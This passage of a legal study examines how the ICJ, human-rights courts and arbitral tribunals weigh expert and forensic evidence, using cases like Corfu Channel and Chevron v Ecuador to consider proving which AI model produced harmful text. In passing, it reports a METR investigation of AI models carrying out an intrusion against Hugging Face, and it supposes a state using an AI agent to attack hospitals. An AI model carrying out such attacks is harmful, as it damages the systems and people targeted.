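Article 50 of the Court's Statute lets it ask any person or organisation, at any time, to carry out an enquiry or give an expert opinion. Article 51 covers the questioning of witnesses and experts at the hearing. Scientists can also speak as members of a state's legal team, as Lima notes in a thesis on experts before the Court. The Court may also consult specialists in private.

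The Court can ask a state for documents under Article 49, and it takes formal note of a refusal. The Court can't order a company to produce anything, because only states can be parties. If the provider of the hospital agent's model is in the accused state, the Court would have to ask that state, which could use its own law to get the logs. If the provider is in a third country, both sides may be unable to produce them.

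### Albania's minefield

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 people died. Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, had seen ships loading mines and leaving port a few days earlier. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the ICJ found this insufficient for a charge of "such exceptional gravity" and never determined who had laid the mines.

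Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines. The Court appointed three naval officers, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, to determine whether anyone could have laid the minefield unseen. Their first report was inconclusive, so the Court sent them to the coast, though one was too ill to go. On a moonless night, they had a 27-metre boat sail without lights past an Albanian look-out post. Observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours and come within about 500 metres of the shore.

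In the Corfu Channel case, the experts concluded that look-outs keeping a normal watch must have noticed the minelaying. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and after the explosions it neither investigated nor protested against the minelaying. The International Court of Justice found that Albania had known about the mines and should have warned the ships, and later awarded Britain nearly £844,000. Judge Zoričić disagreed because the experts had assumed normal weather and a normal watch, and nobody knew which night the minelayers had come.

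The Court held that a state's control over its territory neither proves that it knew what happened there nor shifts the burden of proof. But because that control often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

A government that alone holds a model's logs is in a similar position to Albania, which controlled the waters. If Portugal traced the agent's commands to a foreign ministry's server, the Court would probably not presume that the ministry had sent them. It might accept indirect proof, such as months of traffic that the ministry's security staff could hardly have missed. Portugal could also use Britain's second argument and try to prove that the government knew about the attack and let it continue, without proving who ran the agent. The Court held that states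 must not knowingly allow others to use their territory to violate another state's rights.

In the Corfu Channel case, Albania claimed that British warships had come to spy on its defences, and the ICJ asked Britain for the ships' orders. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The Court judged the voyage by what the ships had actually done and drew no conclusion from the refusal. A government that withheld a model's logs on security grounds could cite that ruling. The state seeking the logs could answer that the judges had plenty of other evidence about the voyage, while a model's logs may be the only record of what the model did.

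Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers entered Albanian waters without permission and cut 22 mines loose, partly to secure evidence before it disappeared. The Court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty but still relied on the evidence from it. By analogy, Portugal would probably break international law if its agents hacked into a foreign provider to copy the logs, but the Court might still consider the copies.

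### Experts as advocates and experts under questioning

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised a pulp mill on their shared river without notifying Argentina, and that the mill polluted the water. The two states disagreed about whether the mill's discharges had caused an algal bloom in February 2009. Both put scientists on their legal teams, so the scientists addressed the judges as counsel and nobody cross-examined them. The Court remarked that it would have found them more useful as expert witnesses. It appointed no expert of its own. It held that Uruguay had breached its duty to notify Argentina, but that Argentina had not proved the pollution.

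In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* (2010), Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought the Court's method indefensible. They argued that no ordinary court can decide unaided whether a two-dimensional or three-dimensional model suits a river. They accused the majority of asking "a few token questions" and then using the burden of proof to settle issues it did not fully understand. They also objected to *experts fantômes*, specialists the Court consults without telling the parties. In their view, nobody could tell from evidence handled this way whether Uruguay had polluted the river. Judge Greenwood, in an opinion published with the judgment (ICJ, 2010), agreed with the majority that Argentina had failed to prove its case, so better questioning might not have changed the result.

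Argentina also asked the Court to shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. The Court refused, but added that a respondent should cooperate by providing the evidence it has. For the hospital case, this suggests that a state with the logs should produce them but won't automatically lose if it doesn't.

Suppose the accused state's legal team includes an engineer from A's provider, who tells the judges that the detector found no watermark in the agent's messages. If the engineer speaks as counsel, Portugal can't ask them for the detector's score or threshold. Portugal should ask the Court to hear the engineer as an expert or to appoint someone to run the test. It would be worse for both sides if the Court consulted a specialist privately, because neither could point out that the specialist had tested the wrong text.

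The International Court of Justice used cross-examination in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Japan was killing whales under permits for scientific research, and Australia argued that the programme was not really for research. Australia called two scientists, Marc Mangel and Nick Gales, and Japan called Lars Walløe. The other side's lawyers and the judges questioned each of them.

The Court asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims, without deciding which scientists were right about whales. Japan planned to take about 850 minke whales a year, and its own expert admitted under questioning that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they calculated their sample sizes. In some years the catch was far below the target, yet Japan had not changed the programme's aims. By twelve votes to four, the Court held that the permits did not qualify and ordered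 Japan to revoke them. Judge Owada, dissenting, thought Australia should have had to prove that the programme was unreasonable.

This approach would help a state that can't inspect a watermark detector. The state can ask why the provider chose a threshold that misses 61% of marked texts, as the public version of SynthID-Text did in one test, and let the judges draw conclusions from a poor answer, without having to prove that the detector is wrong. The analogy is imperfect because Japan had designed the programme itself, whereas a state may know little more about a private provider's threshold than Portugal does.

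### When neither side's figures convince the judges

Between 2010 and 2013, Nicaragua dug channels through a protected wetland that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) later ruled was Costa Rica's, removing nearly 300 trees and clearing 6.19 hectares. The ICJ's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018) sets out how each side's experts valued the loss. Costa Rica's experts priced each thing the wetland had provided, such as timber, cleaner air and habitat, over a 50-year recovery, relying partly on studies from Mexico, Thailand and the Philippines. Nicaragua's experts based their valuation on the $309 per hectare that Costa Rica pays landowners each year to protect habitat. Nicaragua also offered a corrected version of Costa Rica's method.

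| Who valued the loss before recovery | Amount |
|---|---|
| Costa Rica | about $2.8 million |
| Nicaragua | $27,034 to $34,987 |
| Nicaragua, correcting Costa Rica's method | $84,296 |
| The Court | $120,000 |

The judges adopted neither side's method. Costa Rica had no clear evidence of the wetland's condition before the digging, and its method did not account for different parts of an ecosystem recovering at different speeds. The other method relied on payments to landowners, which do not measure what a protected wetland is worth. The judges gave three reasons why $84,296 was too low but showed no calculation for raising it to $120,000. They decided compensation on written argument alone, so neither side could question the other's experts. Including expenses, Costa Rica received about $379,000 of the $6.7 million it had claimed.

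To win compensation, a state must prove "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the unlawful act and the injury. The Court applied this test to each item Costa Rica claimed, and refused to reimburse it for two satellite images because the invoices did not show which area the images covered. A court could reject an invoice from A's provider for the same reason if it doesn't identify the model or the request.

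The ICJ also repeated that it may apply the burden of proof flexibly when the respondent is better placed to establish a fact. A state whose opponent holds the logs would rely on that statement. However, the Court still rejected Costa Rica's claim that the soil refilling the channels was worse than the original, for lack of evidence. Portugal should therefore preserve its own records of how its hospitals' systems worked before the attack.

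### Four experts for eleven billion dollars

In 2005 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Uganda responsible for its army's conduct in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and for failing to prevent abuses in Ituri, a district it had occupied. Negotiations over compensation failed. According to the ICJ's *The Court to arrange for an expert opinion* (2020), the judges decided to appoint four experts to estimate the deaths, destroyed property and plundered resources. They chose a public health professor, a specialist in conflict minerals, an accountant and a peace researcher.

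Uganda objected that this relieved the DRC of proving its claim. Judge Sebutinde, a Ugandan national, agreed that the experts' instructions favoured one party, or else handed the judges' work to the experts. The objection has some force because the DRC had years to collect evidence. But Uganda could comment on the experts' report, and its lawyers questioned all four experts at the hearings in April 2021. No party could have done this with *experts fantômes*.

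The ICJ's *Armed Activities* (2022) puts the DRC's final claims at about $11.35 billion. The Court awarded less than 3% of that.

| Kind of damage | Claimed | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries and other harm to people | $4.35 billion | $225 million |
| Property | $240 million | $40 million |
| Natural resources | $1.04 billion | $60 million |
| The wider economy | $5.71 billion | nothing |

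The DRC claimed compensation from Uganda for 180,000 civilian deaths, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) put the number for which Uganda owed compensation at between 10,000 and 15,000. The Court found the minerals expert's method convincing for gold, diamonds and coltan, but rejected the claims for tin and tungsten for lack of evidence. It also rejected the claim for damage to the wider economy, which failed the causal test. For each of the other categories, the judges chose a lump sum within the range the evidence allowed. The Court ordered Uganda to pay five yearly instalments of $65 million (ICJ, 2022). The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* says the ruling raises new questions about evidence.

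The ICJ required Uganda to prove that a particular injury in Ituri did not result from its failures as occupier. Elsewhere, the DRC bore the burden of proof. The DRC had argued that Uganda could not demand detailed evidence from a district where the occupation had made evidence disappear. The Court shifted the burden because Uganda had a duty to protect people in Ituri and had already been found to have breached it. The Court also repeated that it cannot presume that unavailable evidence would have supported one side.

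Control alone did not shift the burden of proof in *Corfu Channel*, but control together with a breached duty did in Ituri. A state would therefore probably not face a reversed burden merely because it had lost or deleted a model's logs. Portugal would first have to show that the state had a duty to prevent the attack and breached it. Portugal could then prove the amount of its loss more easily, because the Court accepts a lower standard of proof for compensation than for responsibility. The hospitals might recover a lump sum without tracing every delayed operation to a particular command.

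### How certain the Court has to be

The Court's Statute sets no standard of proof, and the judges have worded the standard differently from case to case. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) they required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, in that case genocide, and a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation for the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent it. In *Armed Activities* (2005) they looked for convincing evidence. In *Pulp Mills* the majority named no standard, and Judge Greenwood proposed the balance of probabilities, arguing that a higher standard would make environmental damage almost impossible to prove.

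*Oil Platforms* (2003) is the closest precedent for tracing a weapon to a state. In 1988 an American frigate hit a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States blamed Iran. Other mines found nearby had serial numbers matching those on mines that American forces had seized on an Iranian ship. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were laying mines. A watermark has the same weakness as the serial numbers, because the accused state could reply that thousands of customers use model A.

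In *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, Bills (2025) criticises the Court for setting and applying standards of proof inconsistently and without explaining its choices. She concludes that the judges adapt the standard to the case, within limits, and are most cautious when a finding would seriously damage a state's reputation or interests. Her explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help a state decide in advance how much evidence to collect. The sensible course is to prepare for the highest standard and to plead a less serious charge as well. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain could not prove that Albania had colluded in laying the mines, but it won because Albania had failed to warn ships about them.

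The "fully conclusive" standard does not correspond to any percentage. If an expert calculated a 99% probability that A wrote the commands, the judges would still have to decide whether another explanation, such as an intruder in the ministry's server, remained reasonable.

The Court has also been reluctant to act when a state withholds parts of a document. Serbia supplied minutes of the Yugoslav defence council with passages blacked out, and Bosnia asked the Court to make it produce complete copies. The judges declined, noting that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, and drew no inference from the redactions. Judge Al-Khasawneh objected. If the Court treated a redacted AI log in the same way, Portugal would need independent evidence of what the missing lines contained.

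### Relying on other people's investigations

The judges often rely on facts that others have established. *Recent developments in reliance upon third-party fact-finding* (Becker, 2025) lists three things they consider: whether the source is neutral, how it produced its findings, and what kind of statement it is. Admissions against a party's own interest count for more. The judges give most weight to findings from court-like proceedings with cross-examination. In 2005 they relied heavily on Uganda's own judicial inquiry, the Porter Commission, and in *Bosnia v. Serbia* they relied heavily on the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

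In practice, courts also accept many United Nations reports that nobody tested in this way. Becker points out that they did not always ask how the investigators worked, or whether a UN report and a charity's report that seemed to confirm each other relied on the same sources. If they did, counting the two reports as independent evidence would repeat the error of multiplying test results that share a source. Becker suggests calling the investigators as witnesses.

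METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion would meet some of these criteria better than others. METR is an outside organisation, but OpenAI chose the period under investigation and supplied the transcripts, and no court questioned the researchers. OpenAI's admission that its models had carried out the attack was against its interest, so the judges would probably accept it readily. OpenAI's division of the blame between an unreleased prototype and a product on sale was not clearly against its interest, so it would deserve closer questioning.

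### How trade panels consult experts

Al-Khasawneh and Simma pointed to the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a better model. Its dispute panels can seek information from anyone, and under its food safety agreement they should seek expert advice on scientific questions. In the disputes over the European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, the panels chose scientists after consulting both sides, sent the scientists written questions and then heard them in person.

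This method failed in 2008 because two of the experts had helped to prepare the international safety assessments that the European side disputed. The WTO's Appellate Body held that consulting them had denied Europe a fair hearing. It also ruled that a panel should decide whether a government's assessment has respectable scientific support and coherent reasoning, not which science is right.

The same objection would probably exclude an expert who had helped A's provider design its watermark, although few other people may understand the watermark as thoroughly. A tribunal could instead appoint a specialist from a competing laboratory and have the provider's engineers available for questions, but a competitor has interests of its own.

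Trade panels are more willing than the ICJ to treat a government's refusal to provide information as evidence against it. In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), Canada refused to give a panel information about the financing of a sale of regional jets. The Appellate Body held that Canada had a duty to answer and that the panel could have inferred that the information was harmful to Canada's case, but it did not overturn the panel's decision not to draw that inference. A government that could get an AI provider's logs but refused would run a greater risk of such an inference before a trade panel than before the ICJ.

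### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Russia denied involvement, but the European Court of Human Rights held it responsible in July 2025 in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*.

Investigators from five countries found that fragments in the wreckage of Flight MH17 and in the victims' bodies came from the warhead of a Buk, a Soviet-designed missile. Russia and Ukraine both had Buks, so the type of missile did not identify the state. Photographs and videos posted online showed a launcher moving through separatist territory on the day of the crash, and intercepted calls and phone-mast records supported the route. The investigators compared the launcher's markings with those of launchers filmed in a convoy inside Russia weeks earlier, and concluded in 2018 that it belonged to a Russian anti-aircraft brigade.

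The missile's manufacturer, the Russian state company Almaz-Antey, offered a competing expert analysis that put the launch site near a different village. A Dutch criminal court examined the dispute and rejected that location in 2022. Its judgment mattered because two of the five investigating countries, Ukraine and the Netherlands, were also the applicants before the European Court of Human Rights. Lawyers for one of the four defendants challenged the evidence, and the court acquitted him, so the trial is harder to dismiss as a formality.

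The European court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which can consist of strong, clear and consistent inferences. If a state alone has information that could confirm or refute an allegation and fails to provide it without a good explanation, the judges may draw inferences against that state. Russia stopped taking part in the case in 2022, and the court found that Russia had breached its duty to cooperate. The judges did not need to decide whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired the missile, because they held Russia responsible for the actions of both.

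An AI case could follow the same steps. A watermark or fingerprint would identify the model, as the fragments identified the Buk. Logs, network records or saved prompts would have to connect the model to one operator, as the markings did for the launcher. Like a weapon's manufacturer, A's provider should expect scepticism about its analysis, even if it knows its product best. If a European government alone held the logs and stayed silent, this court would probably be readier than the ICJ to hold its silence against it.

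The hospital case might never reach that stage. The European court can hear a complaint only about people within the accused state's jurisdiction. In the missile case, it had found that Russia effectively controlled the part of Ukraine where the missile was fired. Sending an AI agent over the internet would not give a government that kind of control over a hospital in Lisbon. And if the only logs belonged to an American company, the accused government could truthfully say it had none to hand over.

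## How arbitral tribunals weigh disputed expert evidence

The German firm and A's provider may have agreed to arbitrate their dispute. Companies usually choose one or three arbitrators, and courts in more than 170 countries can enforce the award under the New York Convention of 1958. A court can set an award aside because the procedure was unfair, but rarely because the arbitrators got a fact wrong. If the arbitrators misunderstand a watermark test, the losing company will probably have no way to get the mistake corrected.

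### Who appoints the experts

Many tribunals follow the International Bar Association's Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration, last revised in 2020. The rules bind the parties only if the parties or the tribunal adopt them, though arbitrators often use them as guidance anyway.

Article 5 lets each side appoint its own expert. The expert's report must describe the instructions, methods and sources, and disclose past and present relationships with the parties, their lawyers and the arbitrators. The tribunal can order opposing experts to meet and record what they agree on, what they dispute and why.

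Under Article 6, the tribunal can appoint an independent expert after consulting both sides. This expert can ask a party for access to its documents and systems, and must record any refusal and how it affected the findings. Both sides can see the material the expert used, respond with their own reports, and question the expert at a hearing. Article 8 also lets the tribunal question several experts together, so each must answer the others' points on the spot.

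Few people understand language models well enough to testify about them, and many of those have worked for a provider, own shares in one or depend on one for research funding. This is a reason to use party-appointed experts, because each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. But A's provider can call the engineers who built the watermark, while the German firm may struggle to find a comparable expert who is free to help. A tribunal-appointed expert reduces that imbalance, and the provider may show its weights to a neutral expert but not to a rival's consultant. However, if the tribunal's expert makes a mistake, three lawyers may accept it because they cannot recognise it.

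The best arrangement for the clinic's case is probably for a neutral expert to collect the evidence and run the tests, and for the companies' experts to agree the procedure beforehand and criticise the results afterwards. All the experts should disclose any consulting work, shares, free computing credits or confidentiality agreements that tie them to any of the four models' makers.

A joint expert report can show that a seemingly technical dispute depends on an ordinary fact. If the experts disagree about the clinic's watermark score only because they assume different amounts of editing, the clinic's edit history might settle the point without further testing.

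### When a party withholds evidence

Article 9 allows, but does not require, the tribunal to infer that a document would hurt a party's case if the party fails to produce it without a satisfactory explanation. This applies if the tribunal ordered the party to produce the document or the party did not object in time to a request for it. A similar rule covers other evidence, including testimony.

Arbitrators often refer to a test that the lawyer Jeremy Sharpe proposed in 2006 for drawing inferences from missing evidence. The party asking for the inference should first produce all the evidence it has. The other side must have access to the missing evidence and know, or have reason to know, that it had to produce it. The inference must also be reasonable and fit the known facts. If A's provider ignores an order for its log of 3 March, the German firm should produce its own log and bill before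 asking the tribunal to infer that the provider's log names A. That inference would cover only authorship, not whether A was defective or whether the answer caused the injury.

The provider's strongest reply is that it deleted the log on its normal schedule before anyone complained, since proven loss is a valid reason under Article 9 for not producing a document. The outcome could therefore depend on when the provider received the preservation letter.

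### The judge's hard drives in *Chevron v Ecuador*

In February 2011 a court in Lago Agrio, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, ordered Chevron to pay $18.2 billion over oil pollution by a subsidiary of Texaco, which Chevron had acquired in 2001. Ecuador's highest ordinary court later removed the punitive damages, leaving about $9.5 billion. Chevron alleged that the plaintiffs' lawyers had promised Judge Zambrano a bribe to let them secretly write the judgment. It pursued this claim against Ecuador in an investment treaty arbitration in The Hague.

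Judge Zambrano had testified in a related New York lawsuit that he wrote the 188-page judgment himself on a new office computer, with help from a student secretary. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Second Partial Award on Track II* (2018) describes how the tribunal tested this claim. The tribunal appointed a forensic specialist, Kathryn Owen, who copied the drives of the judge's two computers in Quito with both sides present. She gave identical copies to Spencer Lynch, Chevron's expert, and Christopher Racich, Ecuador's expert. As a result, the experts disagreed almost entirely about how to interpret what was on the drives.

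| Evidence from the drives | Lynch, for Chevron | Racich, for Ecuador |
|---|---|---|
| A file created on 11 October 2010 held 42% of the judgment by 21 December, after 286 saves and about 35 hours open | A page every 26 minutes, with formatting that suggests pasting | About a page a day |
| The old computer had saved every surviving draft | This contradicts Zambrano, who said he used the new one | The computers were linked, so he may have misunderstood where his files were |
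| Excel was open for four minutes in about five months, and not at all in the week when spreadsheet statistics entered the draft | Nobody worked out the statistics on these computers | The usage logs may be incomplete, and the figures may come from an earlier judge's notes |
| Few traces of legal research or translation websites remained | The judge did not find the foreign cases in the way he described | Browsing history disappears with normal use |
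| Users had connected 13 USB devices, which neither expert could examine | Text could have come from them | Nothing shows that they supplied any of the judgment |

Racich accepted under questioning that someone could have opened a document on a USB device, pasted its text into the draft and unplugged the device, leaving no record of what they had copied.

The parties had also given their experts different questions. Lynch mainly examined whether the drives fitted Zambrano's testimony, and Racich whether someone else had written the judgment. After the hearing, the tribunal asked Owen to sort their disagreements into technical and non-technical ones. She met both experts and revised her report after the parties commented on it. She traced several disagreements to the experts' factual assumptions, or to how much old browsing history each expected to survive. Neither side asked to question her,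 and she gave the tribunal no private advice. The parties could therefore check her work, which they cannot do with the ICJ's private advisers.

The arbitrators found that the evidence from the drives came only "tantalisingly close" to an answer. Because Chevron had the burden of proof, the forensic evidence alone did not establish ghostwriting. It did establish that Zambrano's account was unreliable, and that someone had more likely than not drafted material parts of the judgment on another device. A hard drive can show when a user saved a paragraph, but not who composed it. The German firm's log has a similar limit if it records that A answered at 10:05 but not the answer itself.

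### Copied mistakes and doubtful witnesses

The textual overlap was much stronger evidence. The judgment contained material from eight documents that belonged to the plaintiffs' team and that nobody could find in the court's file. Chevron's linguistics expert, Robert Leonard, found that the judgment and one of the team's memoranda shared a passage of more than 90 identical or nearly identical words. Ecuador accepted that the judgment had used three of the eight documents but argued that the plaintiffs might have submitted them informally.

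Some of the copied material was wrong. The judgment and the team's private index both gave a page reference of 75013, but the court's file had 75003. Laboratory reports recorded mercury in several samples as "<7", meaning below the detection limit of 7. The team's database put the "<" in a separate column, and the judgment reported "alarming levels" of 7 milligrams per kilogram. The judgment also counted 1,984 of Chevron's test results where the filed reports had about 935, because the database listed two parts of the same test separately.

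Chevron's experts searched the court's file electronically and read about 100,000 pages by hand without finding the documents. The tribunal observed that proving a negative is nearly impossible, but accepted as overwhelmingly probable that the documents were not in the file. It then expected Ecuador to produce them from the file or explain where they were, and Ecuador did neither. The overall burden of proof stayed with Chevron.

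An expert in the clinic's case should also look for shared mistakes. If the answer cites a dosing guideline that does not exist, and A cited the same one in the firm's other logged answers, that would connect the answer to A more strongly than common medical phrases would. But the expert would have to ask B, C and D similar questions, because models can learn the same false citation from the same web page or from one another. The arbitrators dismissed as speculation Ecuador's suggestion that the judge and a plaintiffs' lawyer had copied one passage from the same unofficial source, but a common source is a serious possibility for two language models.

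The tribunal gave less weight to writing style. Gerald McMenamin, another linguist called by Chevron, compared the judgment with 36 of Zambrano's known writings. In those writings, the judge put a point in years, as in "2.010", about 80% of the time. In the judgment, the point appears in only 1 of the 224 places where it could have been used. From seven such habits, McMenamin concluded that several people had probably written the judgment. Ecuador did not cross-examine him, yet the arbitrators declined to treat his opinion as conclusive. Their caution was reasonable, since a secretary or a copied passage can change the punctuation. It suggests that a stylistic classifier would help the German firm's case but would not be enough to win it.

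The arbitrators also distinguished the source of a figure from its plausibility. The judgment based a $5.4 billion clean-up award on 880 polluted oil pits, supposedly counted from aerial photographs. Ecuador's experts defended 880 as a reasonable number. Lynch showed that removing the entries for the state oil company and for pits with no impact from a list of 916 pits in a court expert's report left exactly 880. The court had denied relying on that report, and the tribunal found that the plaintiffs' team had secretly written the report. Likewise, if A's provider argues that any competent model might have suggested the clinic's dose, that doesn't establish which model did.

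Witnesses played a smaller part. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the tribunal preferred documents from the time to unsupported testimony. Chevron's main witness, the former judge Alberto Guerra, had taken bribes and was living in exile with Chevron's financial support. After watching his cross-examination, the arbitrators believed him but relied on his evidence only where other evidence corroborated it. They invited Zambrano to testify in person or by video, and he did not reply. The tribunal refused Chevron's request for an adverse inference against Ecuador because Ecuador had not caused his absence. It used his New York testimony instead, as both sides had agreed.

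The tribunal also used a plaintiffs' lawyer's diary and emails, and about 600 hours of unused documentary footage, which Chevron had obtained through American court orders. Parties can no longer get such orders solely for an arbitration, so the German firm should not expect similar access to the provider's private messages.

The arbitrators found on the balance of probabilities that the plaintiffs' representatives had written at least material parts of the judgment, although nobody could show exactly how. That standard is lower than the "fully conclusive" proof that the International Court of Justice has required for the gravest accusations. In *Lago Agrio*, a post on the blog Letters Blogatory, an American lawyer explains that he had doubted the ghostwriting claim because some of the plaintiffs' lawyers' emails suggested that they did not know how Zambrano would rule. The tribunal answered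 that the emails had gone to people outside the scheme. He was not sure that this was persuasive, but accepted that the arbitrators had seen Guerra testify and he had not.

### From liability to damages

In its 2018 award, the tribunal held Ecuador responsible because Zambrano had acted as a judge, and because the higher courts had left the judgment in place despite strong evidence of fraud. The tribunal decided compensation separately. Chevron claimed about $793 million in legal costs, plus other losses, in 16 categories, according to IISD's *Chevron to collect over USD 200 million in decade-old arbitration*. Ten of the categories were for separate proceedings, including the plaintiffs' attempts to enforce the judgment in Brazil, Argentina and Canada.

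In November 2025 the tribunal awarded Chevron more than $220 million in legal fees and expenses, less than a quarter of what it had sought (Mealey's, *Split Tribunal Awards Chevron More Than $220M In Fees For Ecuador Fight*, 2025). One arbitrator dissented because he thought Chevron should also recover everything it had spent suing the American lawyer involved in the bribery. In February 2026 the majority made limited corrections, aiming for "reasonable precision" in the total (Transnational Dispute Management, 2026). In July, almost 17 years after it began the arbitration, Chevron asked a court to recognise the award (*Petition to Recognize Arbitration Award*, 2026).

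The German firm should therefore expect to justify each cost it tries to recover from A's provider. It should record what it spends on the patient's lawsuit separately from what it spends on testing the four models or improving its assistant.

### Machine-made signatures in *Churchill Mining v Indonesia*

In *Churchill Mining v Indonesia* (2016), a British mining company and its Australian affiliate claimed more than $1 billion after a regional government cancelled the licences for a coal project in Borneo. Indonesia replied that 34 of the project's documents, including earlier licences, were forgeries. Its handwriting expert concluded that a machine, such as an autopen, had reproduced the signatures. The companies argued that officials might have authorised a mechanical signature.

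The tribunal needed evidence other than the ink to answer that question. Officials testified that they signed such documents by hand, and there was no evidence that the regional government had used a signing machine. The tribunal found, on the balance of probabilities, that the documents were forgeries and that the companies' local partner, which had supplied them and stood to gain from them, had probably arranged the forgery. It did not find that Churchill had taken part, but it dismissed the claims because the company had not investigated properly despite warning signs. An annulment committee upheld the award in 2019.

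A watermark match leaves a similar gap, because it does not show whose request produced the words. The Churchill finding about warning signs could also matter if the firm had bought access to A from a cheap, undocumented reseller that substituted another model. Churchill lost a claim under investment treaties, so the case is not a direct precedent for a contract claim, but arbitrators might still ask why the firm never checked what it was buying.

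### The 2025 guideline on AI

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* covers AI as a tool for conducting a case, such as when a lawyer uses it to search documents or an arbitrator uses it to summarise them. Under the guideline, arbitrators can give directions on how the parties use AI and require them to disclose uses that affect the evidence or the outcome. They can also appoint an AI expert, and they remain responsible for their own decisions. The guideline includes a model agreement and model procedural orders.

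The guideline has no test for proving which model wrote a text, no acceptable error rate for a detector and no rule about keeping logs or model weights. The clinic's arbitrators would therefore decide those questions under the ordinary rules of evidence, but they could use the guideline to make both companies disclose any AI tools used to prepare the expert reports.

### When the provider did not sign

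The German firm may have bought access to A through a large cloud company, with an arbitration clause that only the firm and the cloud company signed. In that case, the tribunal can't order A's provider to produce its logs, weights or watermark key. It would also be unfair to draw an adverse inference against the cloud company for failing to produce records it cannot get. The firm should check whether the cloud company's contract with the provider entitles it to those records, because the tribunal could then order the cloud company to request them.

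The firm might try to bring the provider into the arbitration, for instance because the provider's engineers set up the service and answered the firm's complaints directly. Whether that works depends on the law that governs the arbitration clause. In *Kabab-Ji v Kout Food Group*, arbitrators in Paris held that a company was bound by an agreement it had never signed. The UK Supreme Court applied English law, found that the company was not a party, and refused to enforce the award in 2021. France's highest civil court applied French rules and upheld the award in 2022.

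If the provider does not join the arbitration, the International Bar Association's rules let a party ask the tribunal to take whatever steps the law allows to get documents from it. American law lets arbitrators summon an outsider to appear with documents, but several appeals courts do not let them demand the documents before a hearing, so they might have to hold a short hearing in the United States. German and Portuguese courts can help collect evidence for an arbitration, even one held abroad. Portuguese courts matter here because the clinic, which has the patient's file and its edit history, did not sign the arbitration clause either.

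Arbitrators, like courts, can let only a neutral expert see the weights and key. In the Chevron case, the tribunal first kept all the evidence from the judge's drives confidential. After Racich's report leaked, Chevron asked to publish its side, and the tribunal lifted the restrictions on everything except the copies of the drives. A similar order could let the companies discuss the test results while keeping the weights secret.

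The patient may never learn what the arbitrators decided. Documents from the arbitration can normally be used only in that case, but a party can disclose them when the law requires it. The patient's lawyer should therefore ask the Lisbon court to order the German firm to produce the test results. The award would not bind the patient or the court. The firm could lose in Lisbon because its assistant gave a wrong dose, then fail to recover the money from the provider because the arbitrators were not satisfied that A wrote the answer. The firm can reduce the risk of conflicting findings by agreeing with the provider, before either case is heard, that the arbitrators may use the Lisbon court's expert report and the logs behind it.
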